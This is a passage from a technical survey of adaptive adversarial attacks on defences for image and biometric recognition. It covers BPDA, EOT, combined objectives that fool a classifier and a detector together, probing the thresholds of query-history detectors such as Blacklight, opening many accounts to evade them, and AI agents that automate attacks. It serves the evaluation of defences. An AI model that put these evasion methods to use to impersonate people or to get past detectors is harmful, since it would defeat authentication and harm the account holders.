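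A bank can keep its choice of filter secret and change it every month, so a real attacker may not know the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured the effect of secrecy using images of web-shop pages that AI agents have to read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. Secrecy therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, although the sample was small and the two higher figures could each be off by about 12 points. Even with secrecy, the agents got most of the attacked pages wrong.

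Keeping only the details of a defence secret may also protect less than keeping the whole defence secret. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, consider an attacker who knows the type of detector but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a similar detector on other data and designs adversarial examples that evade it, expecting them to evade the real one too. Carlini and Wagner report breaking detectors both this way and with full knowledge. Partial knowledge can be enough to break other defences too. Knowing only the detector cut the time needed to break Theagarajan and Bhanu's defence from more than 30 hours to minutes. An attacker may also be able to work out a hidden filter by sending queries.

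Keeping the defence secret is a reasonable extra layer of protection, but the operator usually can't tell when the secret has leaked. An operator who relies on secrecy therefore needs to know how much protection would remain without it.

### Approximating a missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues attack filters that give no usable gradient, such as rounding, with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter $T$ when computing the score, but replaces it with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. Since most filters return something close to their input, the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing:

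$$\nabla_x\, s\big(T(x), r\big) \approx \nabla_u\, s(u, r)\Big|_{u = T(x)}$$

The attacker filters the image, finds the direction that would improve the filtered image's score, and moves the unfiltered image in that direction. For example, the eight-level rounding described earlier turns values just below 127.5 into 109 and values just above it into 146. A pixel at 124 has no usable gradient, because raising it slightly doesn't change the filter's output. If BPDA gives an upward direction for that pixel, the attacker can raise it by 1 four times, to 128. The filter then rounds it to 146 instead of 109, so the model's input changes by 37 although the attacker has changed the pixel by only 4.

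Each step of the attack is only approximately right, so the attack often needs more steps than it would without the filter. The attacker also has to keep the real filter in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the purifier PixelDefend with an approximation in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack failed completely.

The replacement function has to behave like the filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that averaging, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly unchanged, so the simple version of BPDA works well against them. It works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. A filter that hardly alters honest users' photographs is therefore convenient for the operator but also easy for an attacker to approximate.

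### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random transformations by looking for a perturbation that works on average. If $t_1, \dots, t_R$ are $R$ random draws of the transformation, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[s(t(x), r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla_x\, s\big(t_i(x), r\big)$$

Averaging gradients over independent draws of a random transformation partly cancels their random errors. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the typical error to a fifth, but each step requires 25 times as many gradient calculations. When a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA for each draw and average the results.

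Some defences run a long calculation for each input, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the steps. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the generator output closest to the input. Athalye and colleagues avoid the search by looking for an adversarial example among the images the generator can already produce, which the defence should in principle return unchanged.

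### Fooling a model and a detector together

An attacker who faces a detector has to fool two models with one input. Carlini and Wagner do this by combining them into one. If a classifier has $N$ labels, they add another label meaning "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N + 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F(x)_i$ is the classifier's raw score for label $i$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's raw output, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra label scores 15 and $G$ chooses it. If the output is −0.3, the extra label scores only 7, so $G$ chooses the classifier's top label. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ choose a wrong label from the original $N$ therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector.

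They used this function against a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate neural network trained on clean and attacked images. The detector was 98% accurate on handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When the attack was designed to evade it, every attempt succeeded, with an average $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. On small photographs, evading the detector increased the average perturbation size by less than 5%.

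Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious function for an attack to optimise often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. If one part of the function varies far more than another, the search can't balance them and fails for reasons unrelated to the detector's quality.

The same idea applies to face matching. An impersonation has to reach the match threshold $\tau$ while keeping the detector's score $d$ below its own threshold $t$, so the attacker tries to make this quantity positive:

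$$m(x') = \min\big(s(x', r) - \tau,\; t - d(x')\big)$$

Suppose the match threshold $\tau$ is 0.34 and the detector threshold $t$ is 0.50. A photograph with a similarity of 0.45 and a detector score of 0.70 matches but gets flagged. If the attacker can lower the similarity to 0.37 and the detector score to 0.45, the photograph passes both checks. The detector still helps, because the similarity is now only just above $\tau$ and a slight disturbance could undo the match.

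Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attack was not designed to evade them. Against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. None of the tests used biometric systems, but several detectors relied on the same principles as those now proposed for faces, including trained binary classifiers and statistical tests.

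### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can stop a gradient attack by making the model more robust or just by making its gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues call the second case *obfuscated gradients*. Adversarial examples still exist, but the standard search can't find them. The gradients may be missing or incorrect, depend on random choices, or vanish or explode over a long calculation.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access. They left out defences with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that they circumvented all seven, which glosses over the partial case.)

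Several of the seven were external defences. The table shows four of them, along with the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients:

| Defence | Images | Perturbation allowed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.3 levels on average | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 8 levels per value | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 9% |
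| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 1.3 levels on average | 55% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 4 levels per value | 15% |

Levels are out of 255, and averages are root-mean-square values. The rows can't be compared directly because the images and budgets differ. Defense-GAN did best, but Athalye and colleagues attribute this to flaws in its generator, which disrupted an attack that should in theory have reduced its accuracy to 0%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both require retraining the model, so they are not external defences.

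Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- Single-step attacks work better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

These signs are useful warnings. Their absence is not evidence of robustness, although some researchers later treated it that way. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. In one test, an adversarially trained network without the noise classified 50.94% of images correctly under ten-step PGD. Adding the noise raised this to 60.60%,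 but when the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, which is lower than without the noise.

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been through some adaptive test. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't show that every defence of the period would have failed. Still, an operator needs to check what a paper's adaptive attack did before relying on the test.

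### Diffusion purifiers after re-testing

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because each input passes through many random denoising steps. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Researchers therefore approximated the gradient, and a bad approximation makes the purifier look stronger than it is.

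Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the purifier's intermediate images and random noise. To compute the gradient, they work backwards and recalculate each step from its saved image. This takes longer, but the memory needed on the graphics processor no longer grows with the number of steps. They also average each gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier.

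The tests covered three kinds of purifier on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 levels out of 255. The energy-based purifier in the table moves the image in small random steps towards images that a trained network rates as more likely, without using a diffusion model.

| Purifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy reported with earlier attacks | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
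| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 70.64% and 46.88% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 54.69% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based | 85.69% | – | 6.08% |

The 70.64% is from the original DiffPure paper, and the 46.88% and 54.69% are from a later attack called DiffAttack. The exact attack brought DiffPure's accuracy only about four points below DiffAttack's published figure. But when Du and colleagues checked DiffAttack's adversarial examples with their own procedure, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%. Diffusion purification therefore loses much of its reported robustness but keeps some against this attack, though a stronger attack could lower the figures further.

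Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes against a random defence. An attack may look successful because one unlucky run of the purifier produced a wrong answer, so Du and colleagues average the classifier's output over 50 runs. Averaging is sensible for measuring the defence, but a face check normally runs the purifier once per attempt, and an attacker may be able to try again. If a photograph gets through in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. Operators of a random defence therefore need to limit repeated attempts.

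The computing time needed to attack these purifiers also protects them less than it may seem. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker version of a diffusion purifier, with only nine denoising steps, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The attack processed about 16 images a day on one data-centre graphics processor. That is very slow for a researcher who wants to test thousands of images, but an impostor may need only one, which would take about an hour and a half.

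Approximate gradients remain a problem in recent tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a purifier for systems that detect AI-generated speech. It uses BPDA and EOT because exact gradients would take too much computing, and it leaves one rival purifier out of the adaptive test because of the computing required. Since BPDA can work poorly against diffusion purifiers, such a test may overstate their robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes that earlier work overestimated the benefit of diffusion purification.

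### Automating the attacker's work

AI agents can write and run code by themselves, which has weakened the argument Tramèr and colleagues made in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one has to suit a particular defence. If that argument held, an operator with an unusual defence would be fairly safe from attackers without expert knowledge.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can produce adversarial examples that defeat a defence when given its description and code. The benchmark has 51 defences with their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. One agent, using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defences with research code. The best agent on research code broke 21%. Because the exercises also implement published defences, much of the gap probably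 comes from the difficulty of working with messy code, which would give little lasting protection.

These results are from March 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed new attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to earlier methods, but attackers could give them BPDA and EOT, which are also public. Although the test did not involve biometric systems, it suggests that operators should not assume attackers lack the skill to adapt. Operators could also use such agents to test defences before buying or deploying them.

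### Twenty-two ways to clean a voice

The broadest adaptive test of input transformations for biometrics is the speaker recognition study by Chen and colleagues. They tested 22 transformations against seven attacks, first with attacks that ignored the transformation and then with attacks that took it into account. Seven transformations were ordinary filters, rounding or noise, and seven were audio codecs. The other eight act inside the recogniser and are versions of feature compression, which groups similar frames of acoustic features and replaces each group with its average.

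The main tests used an open-source recogniser with ten enrolled speakers and 1,000 recordings. Each attack tried to make the recogniser name any wrong speaker, which is easier than impersonating a chosen one. The table shows the share of recordings that the recogniser still identified correctly when the attacks did not account for the transformation. PGD ran for ten steps, the smallest-change attack stopped as soon as the recogniser named a wrong speaker, and FAKEBOB estimated gradients from the recogniser's scores.

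| Transformation | No attack | PGD | Smallest-change attack | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 19.8% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 61.2% | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Median filter | 83.9% | 21.3% | 77.1% | 71.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Opus codec | 88.6% | 17.4% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7% | 2.8% | 83.6% | 76.4% |
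| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 87.4% | 32.0% |
| Best feature compression | 94.0% | 16.3% | 91.4% | 85.5% |

Even when attackers did not adapt to the defence, the result depended largely on which attack they used. A low-pass filter restored 84.6% accuracy against the smallest-change attack and none against PGD. As with rounding for images, perturbations that only just fooled the classifier were easy to undo, whereas PGD keeps altering the recording after it has fooled the classifier. The size of a perturbation was a poor predictor of how hard it was to undo. The single-step gradient-sign attack distorted recordings more than PGD did, but the transformations undid it more easily.

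Most transformations became less effective once the attacks accounted for them. BPDA got past rounding, and EOT got past added noise. Four of the simple filters seemed to resist SirenAttack, a query attack that doesn't use gradients, only because its budget was too small. With a budget ten times as large, adapting the attack lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 0% for averaging, from 53.3% to 0% for downsampling, from 48.0% to 16.3% for a band-pass filter and from 58.0% to 42.0% for a low-pass filter.

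Among the codecs, BPDA worked against MP3 and AAC with a variable bit rate, which adjusts how much data the codec uses from moment to moment. It lowered accuracy under the smallest-change attack by 59.8 points for MP3 and 70.1 for AAC. But it failed against the five codecs with a constant bit rate when the budget was fixed. With no fixed budget, it could still succeed, but it needed perturbations about eight times as large for MP3 and ten times as large for AAC.

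Chen and colleagues attribute this to how much each codec changes the recording. The variable-rate codecs hardly alter it, so BPDA's simple replacement is accurate. The constant-rate codecs alter it more and can shift it slightly in time. A better replacement function, or one that first realigns the original and encoded recordings, might defeat the constant-rate codecs too, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

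Resisting BPDA also did not make the constant-rate codecs secure. An attacker who knows about a codec can still ignore it, and against these codecs that worked better than BPDA. Across all the step sizes tested for PGD and a close variant that ignored the codec, the lowest accuracy was 13.7% for Opus, 5.5% for AMR, 1.7% for Speex, 0.3% for AAC and 0% for MP3. A defence should be judged by its accuracy under the most successful attack, whether or not that attack is adaptive.

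### The best combination and its limits

Chen and colleagues got their best results by combining feature compression with adversarial training in a neural recogniser with 251 speakers. A black-box operator cannot use either method. Under adaptive PGD with 100 steps, adversarial training alone gave an accuracy of 53.83%, and adding feature compression raised it to 85.50%. Other transformations helped much less or reduced accuracy. Adding noise gave 59.22%, and averaging gave 43.12%.

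They then strengthened their own attack on the combination by averaging over 275 random draws instead of 50 and using smaller steps. Accuracy fell to 60.62% on a sample of 1,000 recordings. With adversarial training alone, accuracy fell to 47.0% under the strongest attack settings tested. The combination was still better, and attacking it took 27,500 model evaluations per recording instead of 100. But the earlier figure of 85.50% had also come from an adaptive attack by capable researchers and was about 25 points too high, so surviving one adaptive attack is weak evidence of security.

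Feature compression also shows why a random transformation doesn't protect a classifier the way a secret key protects a cipher. An attacker can average over a few hundred random draws to find a perturbation that often works, without guessing which frames the defence will randomly choose as its starting point. Guessing them would be practically impossible, because there are more than $10^{107}$ possible choices for one second of speech.

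### When the attacker knows the defence but not the weights

In most of the tests above, the attacker knows the recognition model's weights as well as the defence. This is the cautious assumption, but someone attacking a rented service may know less. Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks that could only query the recogniser through the transformation, and these gave a different ranking.

Adapting FAKEBOB to the defence lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-rate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% with constant-rate MP3. The variable-rate versions, which BPDA had broken easily, became harder to attack because their changing bit rate made the estimated gradients unreliable. Added noise and the best version of feature compression also remained effective against FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. An operator whose model is secret might therefore reasonably choose a random transformation, even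 one that would fail if the weights leaked.

That advantage depends on how strong the attack is. FAKEBOB made at most about 10,000 queries per recording (200 rounds of 50 noisy samples), and an attacker with more queries could average out more of the randomness. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting NAttack, another query attack that has broken random defences for images, but they did not test it on voices.

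## Tests with attackers who can only send queries

Attackers who can only send queries can learn about the system only from its answers, and the operator can count, delay or refuse each query. In the voice tests just described, these limits made some random transformations effective, though the same transformations would probably fail against an attacker who has the model's weights. Tests on images are less encouraging, because attackers can also use their queries to learn about the defence.

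### Ordinary preprocessing as an obstacle

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, ran decision-based attacks on an ImageNet classifier and measured distortion, the average $\ell_2$ size of the final perturbations. A standard attack reached a distortion of 3.7 on the classifier alone, and 28.5 when the system resized or compressed each image first. Extra queries did not close the gap, because the distortion levelled off after about 10,000.

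The operator may not have intended any of this as a defence, since almost every image system resizes its inputs. Resizing hinders the attacker because it turns many different inputs into the same processed image. Suppose the system shrinks a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel in 21 and discarding the others. Two queries that differ only in the discarded pixels get the same answer, so the attacker learns nothing from the second.

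The attacker also wastes most of the perturbation on pixels that never reach the model. Its $\ell_2$ size grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed, so the distortion should rise by a factor of about $\sqrt{21}$, or 4.6. In the detailed results for HopSkipJump, an attack that estimates gradients from decisions alone, the distortion rose from 3.6 to 16.5, also a factor of about 4.6.

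An attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid this waste. For resizing, they shrink the photograph themselves, run the attack on the small version, and then look for the smallest change to the full-size photograph $x$ that produces the same result:

$$\min_z \; \lVert z - x \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(z) = u_a$$

Here $t$ is the preprocessing and $u_a$ is the small adversarial image. Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method, because the attacker can't search freely among images that have already been rounded. Sitawarin and colleagues preprocessed the queries before sending them, so that the answers reflected only changes that survive preprocessing. The table gives the distortion for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counted as a success:

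| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing by discarding pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing by blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

JPEG compression made the system easier for the informed attacker to fool. The attacker needed less than half as much distortion as against the classifier alone, presumably because rounding can turn a small change into a large one.

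The informed attacks did not always regain their full strength. Neural compression and some chains of operations kept much of their effect. For an attack aiming at a chosen label, the distortion was 19.1 with no preprocessing. Combining resizing, cropping and JPEG compression raised it to 283.1 for an attacker who did not know about the preprocessing and 153.7 for one who did.

### Working out the preprocessing from answers

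Attackers can often identify the preprocessing by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues first used about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one level in a single pixel but get different labels. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reaching the model will alter one of the labels. The attacker then guesses an operation and changes both images in ways that would not reach the model if the guess were right. If the labels stay the same through repeated changes, the guess is probably correct.

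They tried this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Finding an arbitrary resizing operation took 632 queries on average, but only 49 when the attacker considered only common sizes. Finding the crop took 52, and finding the JPEG quality setting took 70. The attacker only has to do this once and can reuse the result for every later attack on the same system.

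The method works only if the real operation is among the attacker's guesses, so an unusual filter would take longer to identify. The system must also always give the same answer to the same image, which a random transformation would prevent. These experiments all used general images. A face recognition system also detects and aligns the face, and its crop may shift when the image changes, which could make the guesses harder to check.

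### Random noise and random resizing

Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which small amounts of random noise impeded every query attack of the time. Attackers who have the model's weights can average out such noise, as EOT does, and those without the weights can too, but they must send extra queries to do it.

Suppose an attacker makes a small test change that raises the true similarity score by 0.002, while the defence's noise gives each returned score a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the scores before and after the change has a standard deviation of 0.014, seven times the effect the attacker wants to measure. If the true effect is $\Delta$ and the noise is $\sigma$, the number of pairs of queries needed to bring the error down to the size of the effect is

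$$n = 2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

In this example, testing one change takes 50 pairs of queries, or 100 queries in total. An honest user who scores 0.38 against a threshold of 0.34 is four standard deviations above the threshold and will almost never notice the noise.

The attacker can reduce the number of extra queries needed. A test change ten times as large would move the score by about 0.02, which is more than the noise, though it would be a less accurate guide to the next small step. Gradient estimates also combine many test changes, so each measurement can be rough. Noise therefore slows a query attack, by an amount that depends on the attack, but does not make it impossible.

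In the voice study by Chen and colleagues, added noise largely stopped the FAKEBOB attack, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by more than ten percentage points, a large drop for a login system.

The best evidence on random resizing for faces is indirect. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested attackers who randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed each of their queries, by up to 10 degrees or 10%, to get past a detector that refuses queries resembling earlier ones. The model's answers were the same as if the operator had applied the random changes.

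Randomly zooming, rotating and shifting the input cut the success rate of SurFree, a decision-based attack, from 100% to 0% against the face classifier on 100 test photographs. The success rate of NES, a score-based attack, fell from 74% to 0%, but that of the Boundary Attack fell only from 64% to 62%. Random geometric changes may therefore stop some query attacks completely and barely affect others. The test doesn't separate the effect of zooming from those of rotating and shifting.

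### Retries and lockouts

As with the diffusion purifiers, an attacker facing any random defence can submit the same image again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of a break-in rises from 67% after five attempts to 89% after ten. To keep the chance below 1% over five attempts, the defence would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 0.2%.

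The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A fixed defence always gives the same answer to the same file, so resubmitting that file is useless. A 20% success rate may also mean that one altered photograph in five always works and the others never do. In that case, retrying one photograph doesn't help, but an attacker who prepares five different ones again has a 67% chance that at least one works.

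Locking an account after a few failures limits $k$ directly. It works best for verification, where every attempt names the account the attacker wants to enter. But anyone can lock the victim out by failing on purpose, and among honest users, those whom the system often rejects will be locked out most. A service that searches for a face among many people has no named account to lock. A dodging attack doesn't produce failed logins, because the attacker wants the system to find no match.

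### How query-history detectors work

Most detectors look for finished adversarial examples. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that these detectors cannot recognise the intermediate queries of an attack in progress, which are only partly adversarial. Query-history detectors instead look for a series of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the use of query history to detect these attacks. It explains that an attack's queries resemble each other because the attack moves in small steps, and at each step it samples points close to the current image to choose a direction.

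Feng and colleagues describe the parts that these detectors share:

1. A feature extractor reduces each new query to a short description.
2. A store holds the descriptions of earlier queries.
3. A similarity test compares the new description with the closest ones in the store.
4. If they are too similar, the system takes an action, such as refusing the query or banning the account. Otherwise, the query goes to the recognition model.

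This method needs only the inputs, so it works with a black-box model. The 2019 detector uses a neural network to extract features from queries and stores each account's queries separately. It measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and bans the account if that distance is too small.

An attacker can defeat a per-account store by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker switched accounts after each ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts to complete six kinds of attack on small general images, including one account used to find out how the detector worked.

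A detector with a global store compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so using extra accounts doesn't help an attacker. But the comparison has to be fast. Li and colleagues estimate that searching a million small images with the 2019 detector would take 240 times as long as classification.

Their own detector, Blacklight, uses hashes, which are short codes computed so that identical inputs always give the same code and different inputs almost never do. It first rounds every pixel value coarsely, after adding a secret random number called a salt:

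$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + \text{salt}) \bmod 255}{q} \right\rfloor$$

With the usual step $q$ of 50, this leaves six levels. Blacklight then slides a window of 20 values along the image (50 for larger images), computes a hash at each position and keeps the 50 highest hashes. If more than 25 of these match the hashes of a single earlier query, Blacklight refuses the new query. Lookup time stays about the same as the number of stored queries grows.

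A rough calculation shows that this works when queries are nearly identical but weakens as they differ more. Suppose two queries differ by one level out of 255 in every value. If the values are evenly spread, each has a 2% chance of rounding differently, so a window of 20 stays the same with probability $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. About 33 of the 50 hashes should match, and Blacklight refuses the query. If the queries differ by four levels, the probability falls to $0.92^{20}$, or 19%, and only about nine hashes match, though the attacker may still be within a typical budget of 13 levels.

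### Near-zero attack success

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight query attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs and ImageNet. Without a defence, most of the attacks succeeded on most ImageNet pictures. With Blacklight, none succeeded on any of the four collections, even when the attacker kept sending queries after refusals. Blacklight usually flagged an attack within ten queries. It took longer to flag the Boundary Attack, up to 42 queries on average, because that attack starts from an unrelated image.

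These attacks did not adapt to the refusals. Li and colleagues also tested several countermeasures and found Blacklight robust to them. Feng and colleagues confirmed that standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, then designed a stronger attack.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker can tell whether a query was too similar to an earlier one by whether the system refuses it. Feng and colleagues use this to measure the detector's threshold. The attacker adds random noise of a certain size to an image and counts how many of the resulting queries the system refuses. If it refuses too many, the attacker tries more noise, and otherwise less. By repeatedly halving the range, the attacker finds roughly the smallest amount of noise that avoids too many refusals.

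The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack with changes of that size, replacing any query the system refuses with another random one. The estimates are rougher than with smaller changes, but most queries get an answer. The attacker does not need to know which detector the operator uses or how it measures similarity.

Making the detector stricter did not solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of matching hashes that Blacklight tolerates before refusing as a guide to similarity,

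 the attack settled on smaller changes between queries, and when they lowered it, the attack settled on larger ones. The strictest setting raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms as fundamental to such detectors.

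The system could also hide its refusals. Feng and colleagues considered returning random labels, but an attacker might recognise these from their distribution, and an honest user who sent the same picture twice could get a wrong answer. A face matcher could more naturally report that the face does not match. Even then, an attacker could submit a photograph that normally matches, submit it again and see whether the answer changes.

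### The test on faces

Feng and colleagues tested four detectors. Three of them refuse queries, and against each of these at least one adaptive attack succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. The fourth is the 2019 detector that bans accounts, and standard attacks defeated it when spread over several accounts. One of the four detectors was for malicious software, and the others were for images.

Their biometric test used CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and a classifier that assigns each face to one of 307 identities. It was correct for 89.55% of unaltered test faces. They protected it first with Blacklight and then with PIHA, which computes hashes from an image's colours and textures. Each attack had 100 photographs and up to 100,000 queries per photograph. The table gives the success rate of the adaptive attacks and the average number of queries when they succeeded:

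| Attack | Wrong identity sought | Information used | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | A chosen one | Scores | 100%, 7,719 queries | 97%, 7,205 queries |
| QEBA | A chosen one | Decisions | 93%, 8,931 queries | 100%, 6,984 queries |
| HopSkipJump | A chosen one | Decisions | 77%, 31,512 queries | 90%, 30,934 queries |
| Square | Any | Scores | 96%, 211 queries | 100%, 227 queries |
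| SurFree | Any | Decisions | 98%, 167 queries | 100%, 175 queries |
| Boundary | Any | Decisions | 73%, 1,974 queries | 70%, 683 queries |

The standard versions of all six attacks failed against Blacklight. Hiding the scores did not protect the system, since QEBA got it to misidentify 93% of faces as a chosen person using only the system's decisions. Getting a face identified as a particular person took far more queries than getting it identified as any wrong person, which fits the general pattern that impersonation is harder than dodging.

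This was closed-set classification, so the figures don't apply directly to a matcher with a threshold. An attacker who only has to make the classifier rank one of 306 other names as most likely may need fewer queries than one who has to reach a strict similarity threshold.

### Newer detectors

Designers have responded by looking at more than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones, forming a graph. An attack produces a cluster of queries around one image, then another around the next altered version of it, while legitimate queries form scattered groups. The detector scores how tightly each group clusters, and a neural network checks the pattern of links in suspicious groups.

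On the CelebA-HQ faces, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 0 to 8% of the time against this detector, compared with 73 to 100% against Blacklight in the same experiments. The detector did worst on small general images, where one attack succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those attacks needed fewer than ten queries, so the detector had little data to analyze.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. If $\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$ is the change from one query to the next, their measure is the cosine similarity of two successive changes:

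$$\mathrm{DS}_i = \frac{\delta_{i-1} \cdot \delta_i}{\lVert \delta_{i-1} \rVert \, \lVert \delta_i \rVert}$$

Many attacks add independent random patterns $u_1, u_2, u_3$ to the same image. The successive changes are then $u_2 - u_1$ and $u_3 - u_2$. Random patterns with thousands of values are almost perpendicular, so if they have equal length, the measure is close to −0.5. This remains true when the attacker makes the patterns larger, as Feng and colleagues' attack does to avoid similarity tests. A small neural network checks the last 256 values of the measure for such regularities.

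In tests on small general images, Feng and colleagues' attacks succeeded 0 to 5% of the time. But an attacker who sent ten ordinary pictures for every attack query reduced the detection rate to almost zero. Park and colleagues then restored it to more than 99% by adding a filter that ignores pictures unlike any recent query. The filter brings back a similarity test, so an attacker might try to evade it with ordinary pictures that resemble the attack queries.

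*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a defense that collects similar queries and then checks whether the model's scores for them follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. In a test on 20 images from each of two general image collections, no adaptive attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, even when the defense used only the similarity stage.

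That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lee and colleagues may have run a less effective version of the attack. In the same test, the adaptive versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack also had no success against Blacklight on the small images, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%.

The designers of all three detectors ran these tests themselves, mostly with an attack built to defeat older detectors. Blacklight also looked secure when its designers tested it. It still catches attackers who don't adapt, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a new attack that evades it by varying its queries at random. In the same comparison, Blacklight detected 95 to 100% of the runs of competing attacks.

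### Honest users who resemble attackers

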